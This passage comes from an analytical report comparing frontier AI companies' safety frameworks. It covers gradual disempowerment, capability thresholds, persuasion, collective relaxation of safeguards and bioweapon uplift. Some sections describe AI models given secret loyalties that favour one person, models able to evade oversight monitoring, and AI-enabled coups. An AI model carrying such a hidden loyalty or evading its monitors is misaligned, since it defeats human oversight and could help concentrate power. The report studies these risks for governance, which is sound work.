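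Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than today, through investments or state payments, but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In *absolute disempowerment*, they can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. The milder outcome would be hard to notice because the economy could grow strongly throughout.

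Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) draws a related distinction between *decisive* and *accumulative* risks. A decisive risk is a sudden, overwhelming event. The philosopher Toby Ord, for instance, treats an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". An accumulative risk comes from many smaller harms, usually classed as ethical or social, that together pass a critical point. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights weaken society until it can no longer recover from a chain of shocks.

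Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in collapse, while in the milder version of the scenario described by Kulveit and colleagues, everything keeps working but no longer serves people. The two arguments also have different consequences for the frameworks. If Kasirzadeh is right, a company cannot safely cover fraud and biased answers in one policy and catastrophe in another, because those smaller harms help cause the catastrophe.

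In *Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique from the Czech Academy of Sciences, Jedlička (2026) objects that both accounts leave out resistance. All the feedback they describe makes matters worse, and societies slide towards disaster without serious opposition, even though people have often fought over new technologies and changed how they developed. Jedlička adds that people act on what they expect as well as on what has happened. For example, customers who believe their bank will fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money, even if it was solvent. Fear of AI could likewise set off a political conflict long before AI has displaced most workers, and that conflict might be more disruptive than the technology.

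Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this. They argue that people may notice the process and still fail to stop it, because each institution they might use against it is under the same pressure. The main question is whether resistance works when nobody needs the people who are resisting. A strike works because the employer loses the strikers' labour, and nearly all past cases of successful opposition come from a world in which the people resisting were needed. Jedlička is persuasive about the early stages, when workers and voters are still needed, but his examples are weaker evidence about the late ones.

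### A slow harm and OpenAI's five criteria

Suppose a national benefits agency starts using AI to assess claims. At first its officers check every decision. Later they check a sample, and eventually the agency stops recruiting and training officers. Each year it hands AI a tenth of the decisions that people still make. After three years officers make 73% of all decisions (0.9³), and after 20 years about 12% (0.9²⁰). Courts, banks and hospitals do the same. The table applies OpenAI's five criteria for a Tracked Category to this invented case. The verdicts are an interpretation and do not come from OpenAI.

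| Criterion | After 3 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Arguably: each step has a known cause, but nobody has seen the whole sequence | Yes |
| Measurable | No: tests of a model do not track an agency's dependence on it | No, for the same reason |
| Severe | No: decisions are faster and cheaper | Perhaps, if people cannot meet basic needs or a failure stops payments |
| Net new | Partly: agencies relied on software before | Yes: no tool of 2021 could have run the agency |
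| Instantaneous or irremediable | No: the agency can rehire | Yes, if nobody is left who can do or teach the work |

The harm most clearly fails the *measurable* criterion. OpenAI could test whether a model can do a benefits officer's job, but the result would be the same whether an agency had kept its officers or dismissed them. Somebody could measure the agency's dependence, for example by switching the system off for a week and counting how many claims the staff could process. This would test the agency, and an AI developer has no power to do it.

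Whether the harm counts as *severe* and *irremediable* depends on when it is assessed. In the third year it meets neither criterion, and by the time it meets both, the agency may have lost the means to reverse it. OpenAI avoids this problem for AI self-improvement by judging it on where it could lead, and it could judge dependence the same way. But with self-improvement the company can watch its own models and stop, whereas with dependence it would have to predict how thousands of institutions will behave over decades.

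*Net new* is more favourable to slow harms than one might expect, because OpenAI's baseline of 2021 stays fixed while the agency's dependence grows.

The compliance document of May 2026 defines severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, much lower figures than the Preparedness Framework's. But those figures apply to "a single incident", and the benefits agency would have no such incident to report unless its system failed one day with nobody there to take over.

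### Power in a few hands

Kulveit and colleagues describe an outcome that nobody has to want, whereas Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar are concerned with deliberate attempts to take power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, they argue that AI could allow a small group, or even one person, to seize power in a country. The group might come from the leadership of an AI company, the government or the armed forces.

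People who seize or abuse power have always needed help. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can leak a plan or refuse to carry it out. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could remove this check. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. Someone working for a developer could give a model a *secret loyalty*, so that it appears to serve its users but favours that person when it matters. Later models it helped build might inherit the loyalty. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

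The frameworks' safeguards are mostly designed to keep a model from thieves and malicious customers, not from the company's own chief executive. Apollo's report on internal deployment raised the same worry about companies that keep their best models to themselves. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers audit models for secret loyalties, train them to refuse to help with a coup, and make sure that no small group has sole use of the most powerful systems. A company could write the first two measures into a framework like the existing ones. The third limits the company's own leaders, so somebody outside their control would have to enforce it.

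This argument still rests on incentives and history. Nobody has carried out such a coup, and one without human supporters would require AI that can reliably replace large numbers of them. The criticism of the template requires weaker assumptions, because a framework that leaves the final decision to the chief executive offers little protection if the chief executive is the danger.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, reach a related conclusion for different reasons. They want the law to regulate large AI developers as companies, as it does in finance and insurance, because a system's risks increasingly depend on the software around the model and the computing power behind it. Rules for the company could cover matters that no test of a model would reveal, such as who is allowed to give the model orders.

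### Safety outside the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in a 2024 essay that safety is not a property of AI models, and they doubt that examining a model can show whether it is safe. Their standard example is phishing, the use of fake messages to steal passwords. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the person who requested it will use it to sell insurance or to rob bank accounts, and the email is harmful only in the second case. They therefore see better defences in email filters, browsers and banks, which can check the sender, the link and the transfer.

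*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) predicts that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new methods even when the technology is ready. On this view, a jump in a model's abilities is not a jump in danger, and there is time to build *resilience*, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. The paper argues that trying to keep dangerous models in a few hands is brittle, because one leak defeats it, and that it also concentrates power.

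Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* comes close to this view. Its two writers, who claim no expertise in AI, have spent much of their careers separating real environmental risks from predictions of apocalypse. They expect new risks to resemble old ones more than people generally acknowledge, and they expect the remedies to be less sweeping. They do not dismiss the danger, and they point out that software can do terrible damage without being self-aware.

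Resilience works best against moderate harms that leave time to learn. Banks have learned from millions of small frauds, but a society cannot learn that way from engineered pandemics. Karnofsky's reason for having thresholds was that some harms leave no time to respond. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that controls on use can be at least as burdensome as rules for models, because they raise costs for everyone who wants to adopt AI.

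A government can pursue both approaches. The International AI Safety Report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) has chapters on companies' risk management and on building societal resilience. It also treats systemic risks, including effects on jobs and human autonomy, as a separate category from malicious use and malfunctions.

### What the companies can answer

The companies' easiest reply is that other policies deal with these harms. That works fairly well for persuasion, where usage rules can stop a political campaign from using a chatbot. It doesn't help with the benefits agency, which is a lawful customer using the product as intended, something no usage policy would forbid.

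A better reply is that no single developer can set a threshold for a harm that many firms cause together. *TASRA* (2023) classifies large-scale risks from AI by whose actions lead to the harm, whether those people are united, and whether they intend it. A chief executive's coup would be the deliberate work of a small, united group, whereas growing dependence on AI comes from the actions of thousands of people who are neither united nor ill-intentioned. If five developers each supplied a fifth of the public sector and one withdrew, its customers would move to the other four. Kulveit and colleagues concede much of this, saying that aligning individual AI systems is not enough and that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

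The reply is a good reason for companies not to set a threshold themselves, but they should still help those who could. A developer knows how many hospitals and ministries use its models and for which decisions, while a regulator may not. Companies could publish this information without promising to halt anything.

Karnofsky and the Frontier Model Forum reply that a longer list of risk categories would weaken the rules on the worst dangers. False alarms partly support this. If each category had an independent 5% chance of wrongly stopping a launch, three categories would stop about 14% of safe models (1 − 0.95³), and ten would stop about 40%. But the objection applies only to categories that can stop a launch. OpenAI could add institutional dependence to its Research Categories, which have no thresholds and so cannot stop one.

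Expert opinion partly supports the companies. Experts surveyed in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* predicted that the most severe risks would be dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics and weaponization. The frameworks deal with dangerous capabilities and weaponization, but none of the three main ones has a threshold for competitive dynamics, which Kulveit and colleagues' whole argument rests on. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) cites a different list, a Chinese classification that includes cognitive and ethical risks alongside those from models and data.

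### Where these critics contradict one another

A company could not satisfy all of these critics by adding their concerns to its framework. Khlaaf and Myers West reject unverifiable claims about AI's future powers, which would commit them to rejecting most of *AI-Enabled Coups* and *Gradual Disempowerment* as well as the companies' own scenarios. Maynard would like companies to take responsibility for more of the orphan risks, but companies would then be deciding more questions that Khlaaf and Myers West think they have no right to decide.

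Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Kulveit and colleagues that change will probably be gradual, but they draw opposite conclusions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that slow adoption gives institutions time to adapt. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions lose their independence by adapting, so the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on may be weakening at the same time. Evidence from agencies that have used AI for several years could help settle this. Narayanan and Kapoor's view would be stronger if those agencies still employ people who can overrule the AI and sometimes do. Kulveit and colleagues' view would be stronger if overruling has become rare even when the AI is wrong, or if the staff who could do it have left.

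The sharpest practical conflict is over access. Davidson and colleagues want more than a small group to have the most capable systems, and Narayanan and Kapoor distrust attempts to keep models in a few hands. But the bioweapon threshold is meant to give as few people as possible unguarded access to certain abilities. Some measures serve both aims, such as giving several independent bodies supervised access to a model while keeping its weights secure. But a developer that reserves its best model for its own staff and a few government customers reduces the risk of misuse by strangers while making it easier to seize power.

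## How far the frameworks really agree

Companies that share a template can share its mistakes, but only to the extent that their frameworks are alike. In December 2025, METR compared twelve frameworks and found the same few elements in most of them. Seven months later, other researchers compared the three leading companies' capability thresholds and found that outsiders could hardly match one company's thresholds with another's. These findings can both be true because METR recorded whether a framework contains an element, such as a capability threshold, while the later study examined what the thresholds require.

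### What METR counted

METR looked for nine elements in each framework.

| Element | Frameworks that have it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
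| Elicitation, or drawing out a model's full ability in tests | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| Timing of tests | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Accountability | 12 | None |
| A plan for updating the framework | 12 | None |

On average, a framework has 82% of the elements (89 of a possible 108), but the companies vary widely. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft have all nine, while Naver and Nvidia have five and Cohere has four. The three elements that every company has are also the least distinctive, since almost any corporate policy on a risky product would include safeguards, some form of oversight and a plan for revision. The companies differ more on thresholds, halting and elicitation, the elements that set the template apart from such policies. All three policies that METR studied in August 2024 had capability thresholds, but only six of the nine companies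 that joined later have them.

Counting elements is also a poor way to judge their quality. METR credits all twelve companies with accountability because each expresses some intention to oversee its own policy. SaferAI, which looked for specific mechanisms, gave seven of the same twelve companies a zero for internal audit.

The threat models that METR finds most often are help with biological weapons, cyberattack, and the automation of AI research. METR lists eleven companies that cover chemical or biological weapons and eleven that cover cyberattack, counting Cohere's concern with malware, but only six that cover the automation of AI research. METR also cautions that each policy is unique. Cohere and Nvidia, for example, list illegal discrimination alongside misuse, and xAI and Magic rely on numerical benchmark scores much more than the others do.

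### Cyberattack: two levels, one level and none

METR lists cyber operations among the threats that Anthropic's version 2.2 covers, although Anthropic had set no threshold for them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) shows such gaps by placing the three companies' wording side by side. The table summarizes that comparison.

| Company | Level | What a model must be able to do |
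|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities |
| OpenAI | Critical | Find unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems and build working exploits without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal |
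| Google DeepMind | Cyber uplift level 1 | Give enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Anthropic | None | Version 2.2 put off setting a threshold, and version 3.0 dropped the category |

The comparison uses the 2025 versions of OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks, but Google DeepMind kept the same wording when it revised its own in April 2026. Anthropic still had no cyber threshold in version 3.4, which took effect in July.

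Anterola and colleagues think OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's single level describe roughly the same harm, so the two companies could agree on a common minimum at that level. But OpenAI defines its level by what a model can do, and Google DeepMind by how much harm would follow, so the same model could reach High at OpenAI without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. OpenAI's Critical level has no counterpart in either of the other two companies' frameworks.

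Their risk model helps to explain how. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the damage each success does. An attack with several phases succeeds only if every phase does, so they multiply the chances for each phase to get the overall chance of success. A hypothetical attack with four phases that each work 70% of the time would succeed 24% of the time (0.7⁴). An AI model that made one phase, the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities, completely reliable would raise this to 34% (0.7³). That model would meet OpenAI's description of High. But if attackers made no more attempts, expected harm would grow by less than half, and Google DeepMind might not call the increase severe. If the model also let them attack ten times as often, expected harm would be about 14 times what it was.

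Google DeepMind's framework puts no figure on "severe scale", so an outsider cannot do this calculation for the company. Anterola and colleagues want to replace such wording with a common minimum standard for thresholds, expressed as expected harm, and a shared way of measuring it. They call this harmonisation. Any company could still choose a stricter threshold. The calculation would also depend on how a company releases a model. They assign a value of 1 to public access through the developer's own servers, a lower value to restricted access, and possibly a higher one to freely downloadable weights.

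Their numbers are much less certain than their method. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth of that estimate, and the researchers treat them as a lower bound. The success rates, attack volumes and multipliers for each kind of release are the researchers' illustrative values. A floor based on these values would look far more precise than the evidence allows, but it would still be easier to challenge than "severe scale" because a critic could say which number was wrong. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found the evidence too thin to propose any figure.

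A common floor would make it harder for a lax company to claim the same standard as its rivals and so pressure them to loosen theirs. But if all the companies used the same attack simulation and it left out an important technique, they would all miss that technique, and a stricter threshold on the same simulation would not reveal the gap. Companies would also need to keep different tests of their own.

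### Why AI research is easier to align

For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose choosing a measure of AI progress, establishing its normal trend, and checking whether a new model breaks that trend. They don't try to estimate the harm itself, because faster progress could make many other dangers worse and there is no single path to harm that they could model. Their method avoids guesses about attackers and damage, and they find that it fits the language of all three companies.

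Google DeepMind has a threshold for models whose use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. Anthropic's threshold is double the normal rate of progress, if automated research could plausibly account for much of the increase. OpenAI's Critical level can also depend on faster progress that lasts several months. Google DeepMind and Anthropic each add a second test, for full automation. At Google DeepMind, a model must be able to do the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost. At Anthropic, models must be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

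Frameworks with similar wording can still lead to different judgments. Anthropic had to clarify its own definition twice within five months. Version 3.0 of its framework described two years of progress compressed into one, which could mean either that AI capabilities improved twice as fast or that researchers became twice as productive. Doubling productivity may not double progress, because research also depends on computing power. In April 2026 Anthropic specified that it meant the rate of progress.

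Another difficulty came up by July. If AI tools doubled a pace of progress that would otherwise have fallen to half its usual level, AI would be doing as much work as in a real doubling, but nobody would see any acceleration. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the trend would give no reason to expect a runaway increase. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

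The approach is also better at confirming a change than at warning of one, because a company can recognise a break in a trend only after collecting enough results to separate it from ordinary variation. Google DeepMind's wording makes this delay explicit by referring to a model that "has been used" to accelerate development. Anthropic also counts acceleration that it expects, which allows earlier action but brings back the judgement that a measured trend was meant to replace. The companies may find this threshold the easiest to agree on partly because it requires so little prediction.

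### Persuasion leaves one framework and enters another

Two of the three leading companies moved in opposite directions on persuasion and manipulation in 2025. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework on 15 April, and Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own on 22 September. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework* (2025) listed that threshold first among DeepMind's changes.

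Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold describes a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as the likely result. Its April 2026 revision still called the threshold exploratory but recommended stronger security for models that reach it, including protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Anthropic has never set a threshold for persuasion. Of the other nine companies that METR lists, only Nvidia names persuasion as a risk. OpenAI brought manipulation back in May 2026, in the document it wrote to comply with the law, but without tiers of danger.

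A month later, a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford provided better evidence on how persuasive AI had become. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reported that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money.

These results weaken one reason for leaving persuasion out. Anthropic had said that the ability was not yet understood well enough, but researchers can evidently measure it and compare models with skilled people. The results don't establish that the harm would be severe. In Anterola and colleagues' formula, they help to estimate how often an attempt succeeds, but not how many attempts a propagandist would make or how much damage each would do. It is also easier to persuade somebody to give to charity than to change their vote or political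 loyalty. Google DeepMind could accept every figure in the preprint and still conclude that a model was below its threshold.

This episode is good evidence that the companies do not simply copy one another's lists. They had much the same research, yet one removed persuasion from its list, one added it provisionally and one left it out because it knew too little. Google DeepMind's modest security for manipulative models rests on the assumption that society can correct slow harms, and OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion probably does too. If slow harms are as hard to stop as critics such as Kulveit believe, both companies have misjudged persuasion for the same reason, despite their opposite decisions.

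### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic called version 2.2 of its policy a public commitment not to train or deploy a potentially catastrophic model without measures to keep the risk acceptable. In version 3.0, a rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026, it dropped the promise to hold to this regardless of what its rivals do.

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thought the old policy was meant to do three jobs at once: tell the world what would make AI safe, give Anthropic a basis for assessing risk in public, and set targets for the company's own staff. Anthropic now handles each job separately. A table in the policy recommends safeguards for the whole industry. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the dangers of Anthropic's models, including some that only its staff use. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets company goals that Anthropic calls "not hard commitments".

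Karnofsky's main reason was that targets motivate people only if they are demanding but achievable. He credits the old policy with making Claude much harder to jailbreak, because many teams had to work towards one public standard. The next standard would probably have required Anthropic to protect its model weights from state-backed attackers. The company's leaders thought its models might well need that protection within two years, and he saw no way to provide it in time without something close to a pause, possibly for years. Staff could try projects that were unlikely to succeed, or make small improvements and hope that the deadline would not arrive. He also doubted that a pause by Anthropic alone would alert anyone, and expected it to make the company look alarmist and help its rivals.

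Anthropic's own explanation focuses on those rivals. It argues in the policy that if a careful company stops and the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. A critic could reply that the old rule was supposed to be hard to meet, and that Anthropic removed it when it was about to matter. Karnofsky's account partly confirms this, though he thinks no company would have kept such a promise, and that it was better to admit this early than to break the promise later.

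The new goals do seem to lead to work. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company planned to develop an internal method that could find jailbreaks as well as all the participants in its reward programme combined. It reports meeting this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with reward programmes that ran from April to September. But Anthropic set the goal itself and judged its own result, and a company can meet every goal it thinks achievable while the risk remains too high.

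Anthropic has amended the policy four times since February, mostly on governance and definitions:

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold; confirms that Anthropic may pause even where the policy does not require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside review of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers |
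| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapon |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revises the AI research threshold; guarantees fully unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff; requires disclosure of redactions |

The rewrite also departs from two of the template's assumptions. Anthropic now refers to "capability or usage" thresholds. Its threshold for misaligned AI depends partly on how heavily people rely on a system and what sensitive assets it can reach, so the same model might cross it at one company but not at another. Anthropic also plans to let independent reviewers see almost complete Risk Reports and publish their disagreements, which gives outsiders more influence than before over how the public judges the danger. It must obtain a review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a model has crossed the threshold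 for automated AI research and the public report leaves out important information. The reviewers cannot block a release.

### Google DeepMind's version 3.1

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework on 17 April 2026, two months after Anthropic's rewrite. Google DeepMind (2025) announced it in a note added to its post about the previous version. The main addition is the Tracked Capability Level, which sits below the existing Critical Capability Levels and covers harm that would be significant but not severe. Google DeepMind set one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and another for models that might evade oversight.

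The level for evading oversight makes the larger difference. Version 3.0 had an exploratory section on misalignment, but releases did not depend on it. Under version 3.1, a model reaches this level when it can evade basic monitoring well enough that Google DeepMind cannot rule out a serious loss of human control. The company must then judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing the model or putting it to "high-risk" internal use, such as building security systems or automating AI research. The "high-risk" category replaces the earlier limit to "large-scale" internal use. The company may consider what a model tends to do as well as what it can do.

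Google DeepMind's new governance section is a single paragraph that mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews but doesn't identify who makes the final decision. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, praises the tracked levels and better security but finds the governance section thin and notes that the framework still depends on the company's internal judgement.

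The two revisions are more alike than they first appear. Both companies now pay more attention to internal use and to a model's propensities, as Apollo and other critics had urged. For models that could automate AI research, Google DeepMind recommends Security Level 4 on a scale developed by RAND, and Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with" that level. Both present this as something the whole industry should do, and neither promises to do it alone.

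### How companies could relax together

The three companies each have a clause that lets them relax when a rival is careless, but the terms differ. Google DeepMind may consider rivals' safeguards both when it releases a model and when it protects the model's weights, because it may judge its security adequate if it matches the security of other models with similar abilities. For AI research and misalignment, it may still compare security, but it does not list rivals' safeguards as a reason to relax its deployment controls.

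A single company can have good reason to think this way. If attackers can already use several unguarded models of equal ability, guarding one more prevents little harm. But security could fall across the industry if every company follows the same rule. Suppose three companies would each choose a security level of 8 out of 10 on their own, while a fourth chooses 3. If each of the three may match its weakest comparable rival, all of them may drop to 3. Google DeepMind's text does not specify whether "other models" means the weakest, the average or the best, so the rule could permit or forbid this.

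Companies could also weaken their safeguards through honest mistakes, even without a reckless rival. A developer rarely knows exactly how well another protects its models. Suppose two companies take turns matching each other's safeguards, and each underestimates the other's by 10%. After six turns, the safeguards would be at 53% of their original strength (0.9⁶). OpenAI's stricter conditions make this less likely, especially the requirement to protect its own model better than the rival does. If both companies had to meet that requirement, neither could use the other as a reason to weaken its safeguards.

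Anthropic relies on disclosure and approval. If it thinks the industry-wide risk from AI is high but continues partly because rivals pose similar risks, its Risk Report must explain how the company compares with them, what benefits justify continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When the comparison plays a major part in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Under version 2.2, neither had to approve a release. The new rule at least requires Anthropic to admit that a risk is high when its own share of it is small.

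Version 3.4 also has clauses meant to strengthen safeguards. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a model that crosses its AI research threshold, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all competitors with such models can make strong arguments for their safety, Anthropic will match them or wait until it can. If a single rival adopts a markedly better safeguard at reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up but won't necessarily delay.

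The clause about all competitors will rarely apply, because one secretive company is enough to prevent it. If each of four competitors had an independent 80% chance of giving strong evidence of its safety, all four would do so only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Karnofsky himself expects these commitments to have little effect, good or bad, mainly because it is hard to know what competitors are doing.

Clauses like these can spread one company's error to others, even if each company judges the danger for itself and they have no common list of hazards. If one company wrongly decides that its model needs few safeguards, others may cite its release as grounds for relaxing their own safeguards.

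### Copying, pressure or the same good idea

The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), described three ways organisations in the same field come to resemble one another. Under *coercive* pressure, they conform to the demands of governments or other organisations they depend on. Under *mimetic* pressure, organisations that are unsure what to do copy ones that seem successful. *Normative* pressure comes from a profession whose members train similarly, belong to the same networks and move between employers. DiMaggio and Powell warned that organisations can become alike this way without becoming more effective. Their paper is not about AI, and applying it to the frameworks is this report's interpretation.

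Government pressure explains when companies published their frameworks better than it explains what the frameworks contain, since the Seoul commitments set a deadline but didn't list hazards. Governments may have more influence from now on, because California and the European Union have made parts of the template compulsory.

There is direct evidence that companies read and used each other's work. Google DeepMind's version 3.1 acknowledges a "broader conversation" about frameworks and cites METR, Anthropic, OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum. OpenAI says Meta's framework informed its five criteria. Anthropic wrote in October 2024 that it wanted to offer an example that might inspire others. DiMaggio and Powell also expected organizations to imitate each other under uncertainty, and nobody knows which safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

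But if the companies mainly copied a leader, they should also have followed its changes. Google DeepMind added manipulation after OpenAI had dropped persuasion. It kept radiological and nuclear weapons after Anthropic had removed them, and added a new tier of thresholds when Anthropic was moving away from fixed safeguards for each level. The comparison with Anthropic is weak evidence, because a large company can't be expected to copy a rewrite within two months. The comparison with OpenAI is somewhat stronger, because Google DeepMind added manipulation five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion.

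The normative route probably explains the most. METR advised several companies before the template existed, and the Frontier Model Forum brings their staff together to compare definitions. Karnofsky worked on the original idea with METR and later rewrote Anthropic's policy as an employee. RAND's security levels clearly serve as a professional standard. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both use them and choose the same level for the same danger, which would be unlikely if each had started from scratch.

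The companies could still have reached much of the common ground independently. Any competent group asked how AI might help to kill thousands of people would soon think of pathogens and cyberattacks, so agreement on these dangers is poor evidence of copying. An unusual mistake that appeared in several frameworks would be better evidence. The frameworks do share gaps, such as the weak search for unknown risks, but each company could easily have neglected that work on its own because it is difficult and nobody demands it.

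The exception for reckless rivals is more likely to have been copied. METR proposed one in 2023, before any of the companies had a framework with wide support, and all three now have a version. But each company could also have thought of the exception on its own, because it lets the company keep up with its competitors.

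## The biological weapons threshold put to the test

The frameworks agree most closely on biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compared the wording used by the Forum's six members and found that all of them, with slight variations, consider a model dangerous when it gives people with limited scientific training significantly more help in obtaining, making or using a biological weapon than other resources already offer. The Forum called this an "emerging consensus" among AI companies and biosafety experts, based on discussions that also included academics and government officials.

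Biology is also where outsiders can best check whether such a consensus is right, because researchers can give novices an AI model and test what they can do in a laboratory. One team did this in the summer of 2025.

### One threshold in three wordings

The table gives the thresholds that the three leading companies had in force during 2025.

| Company | Who receives the help | What the help achieves | Baseline |
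|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Significant help in getting and using a weapon | Online resources of 2023 |
| OpenAI | "Novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Meaningful help that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat | Tools of 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | People with low to medium resources | Uplift that causes additional expected harm "at severe scale" | None in the threshold's wording |

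Anthropic and OpenAI describe a person who lacks training, while Google DeepMind describes one who lacks resources. A skilled biologist with little money would fit Google DeepMind's description but not the other two. The baselines also differ. OpenAI's baseline year comes before the release of the first widely used chatbots and Anthropic's does not, so OpenAI might count some help as new that Anthropic would not. Amazon and Meta compare their models with whatever is publicly available now. The Frontier Model Forum considers fixed years useful but worries that they may become too rigid as other tools and defences change, and it leaves the choice of baseline open.

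The choice between "and" and "or" can also change what a threshold requires. When Anthropic announced its stronger safeguards in May 2025, a footnote described help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" weapons, while the main text described people trying to "create/obtain and deploy" them. Read literally, the footnote covers help with any one stage, while the main text covers only help that takes someone from getting a weapon to using it. Anthropic's 2026 policy uses "and", as the main text did.

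"Significant" is vaguer still, because it could refer to a ratio or to an absolute increase. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of planning an attack well, a 5% chance of then making the weapon and a 5% chance of then using it successfully. The whole attempt succeeds about once in 800 tries (0.5 × 0.05 × 0.05). A model that made the planning certain to succeed would raise this to once in 400. That doubles the chance of success but adds only about 0.1 percentage points, so whether the increase counts as significant may depend on which measure is used. Anterola and colleagues think the companies' lower thresholds are close enough to harmonise in principle, but call the convergence "only textual".

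The companies agree less about dangers above that level. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a second, higher threshold, which covers helping experts or creating new kinds of weapon. Google DeepMind has no equivalent, since the level it added in April 2026 is below its existing one.

### Acting before the evidence was in

Anthropic and OpenAI both activated their stronger safeguards in 2025 without proof that a model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic had largely made its decision before it had test results for Claude Opus 4. After releasing the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, it resolved to apply the safeguards to its next most advanced model whether or not they had proved necessary. It wanted to have them ready before they were required, and it expected to learn from running them. The test results gave it further reason, since Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some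 of the biology tests and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried.

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent two months later, it argued that its earlier models had already been "on the cusp" of the High level, and that a series of small improvements could take a model past the threshold even if no single one looked important. The test results were mixed. Every model that OpenAI compared, including the older GPT-4o, beat the average human score of 40% on questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, but none reached the median expert's 42% on questions about faulty laboratory protocols.

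OpenAI also asked seven biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with a version of the agent that would not refuse their requests. The experts thought the agent would particularly benefit graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. Beginners would still need practical skill and judgement, and the agent made mistakes that could set back even a semi-experienced person by months.

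OpenAI took the same precaution for GPT-5 in August, again acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence. One staff member said releasing ChatGPT agent without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", Fortune reported. *Risky Business*, an analysis from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, listed the decision to act "even without definitive evidence of risk" among the practices that other developers should copy.

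The two companies reached the same decision within two months of each other, but they had relied on some of the same people and tests, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Anthropic consulted SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and OpenAI had SecureBio test its agent. According to Anterola and colleagues, both companies use SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory problems. If such tests exaggerate what a beginner can do with a model's answers, both companies would overestimate the danger.

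### 153 beginners in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant work. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

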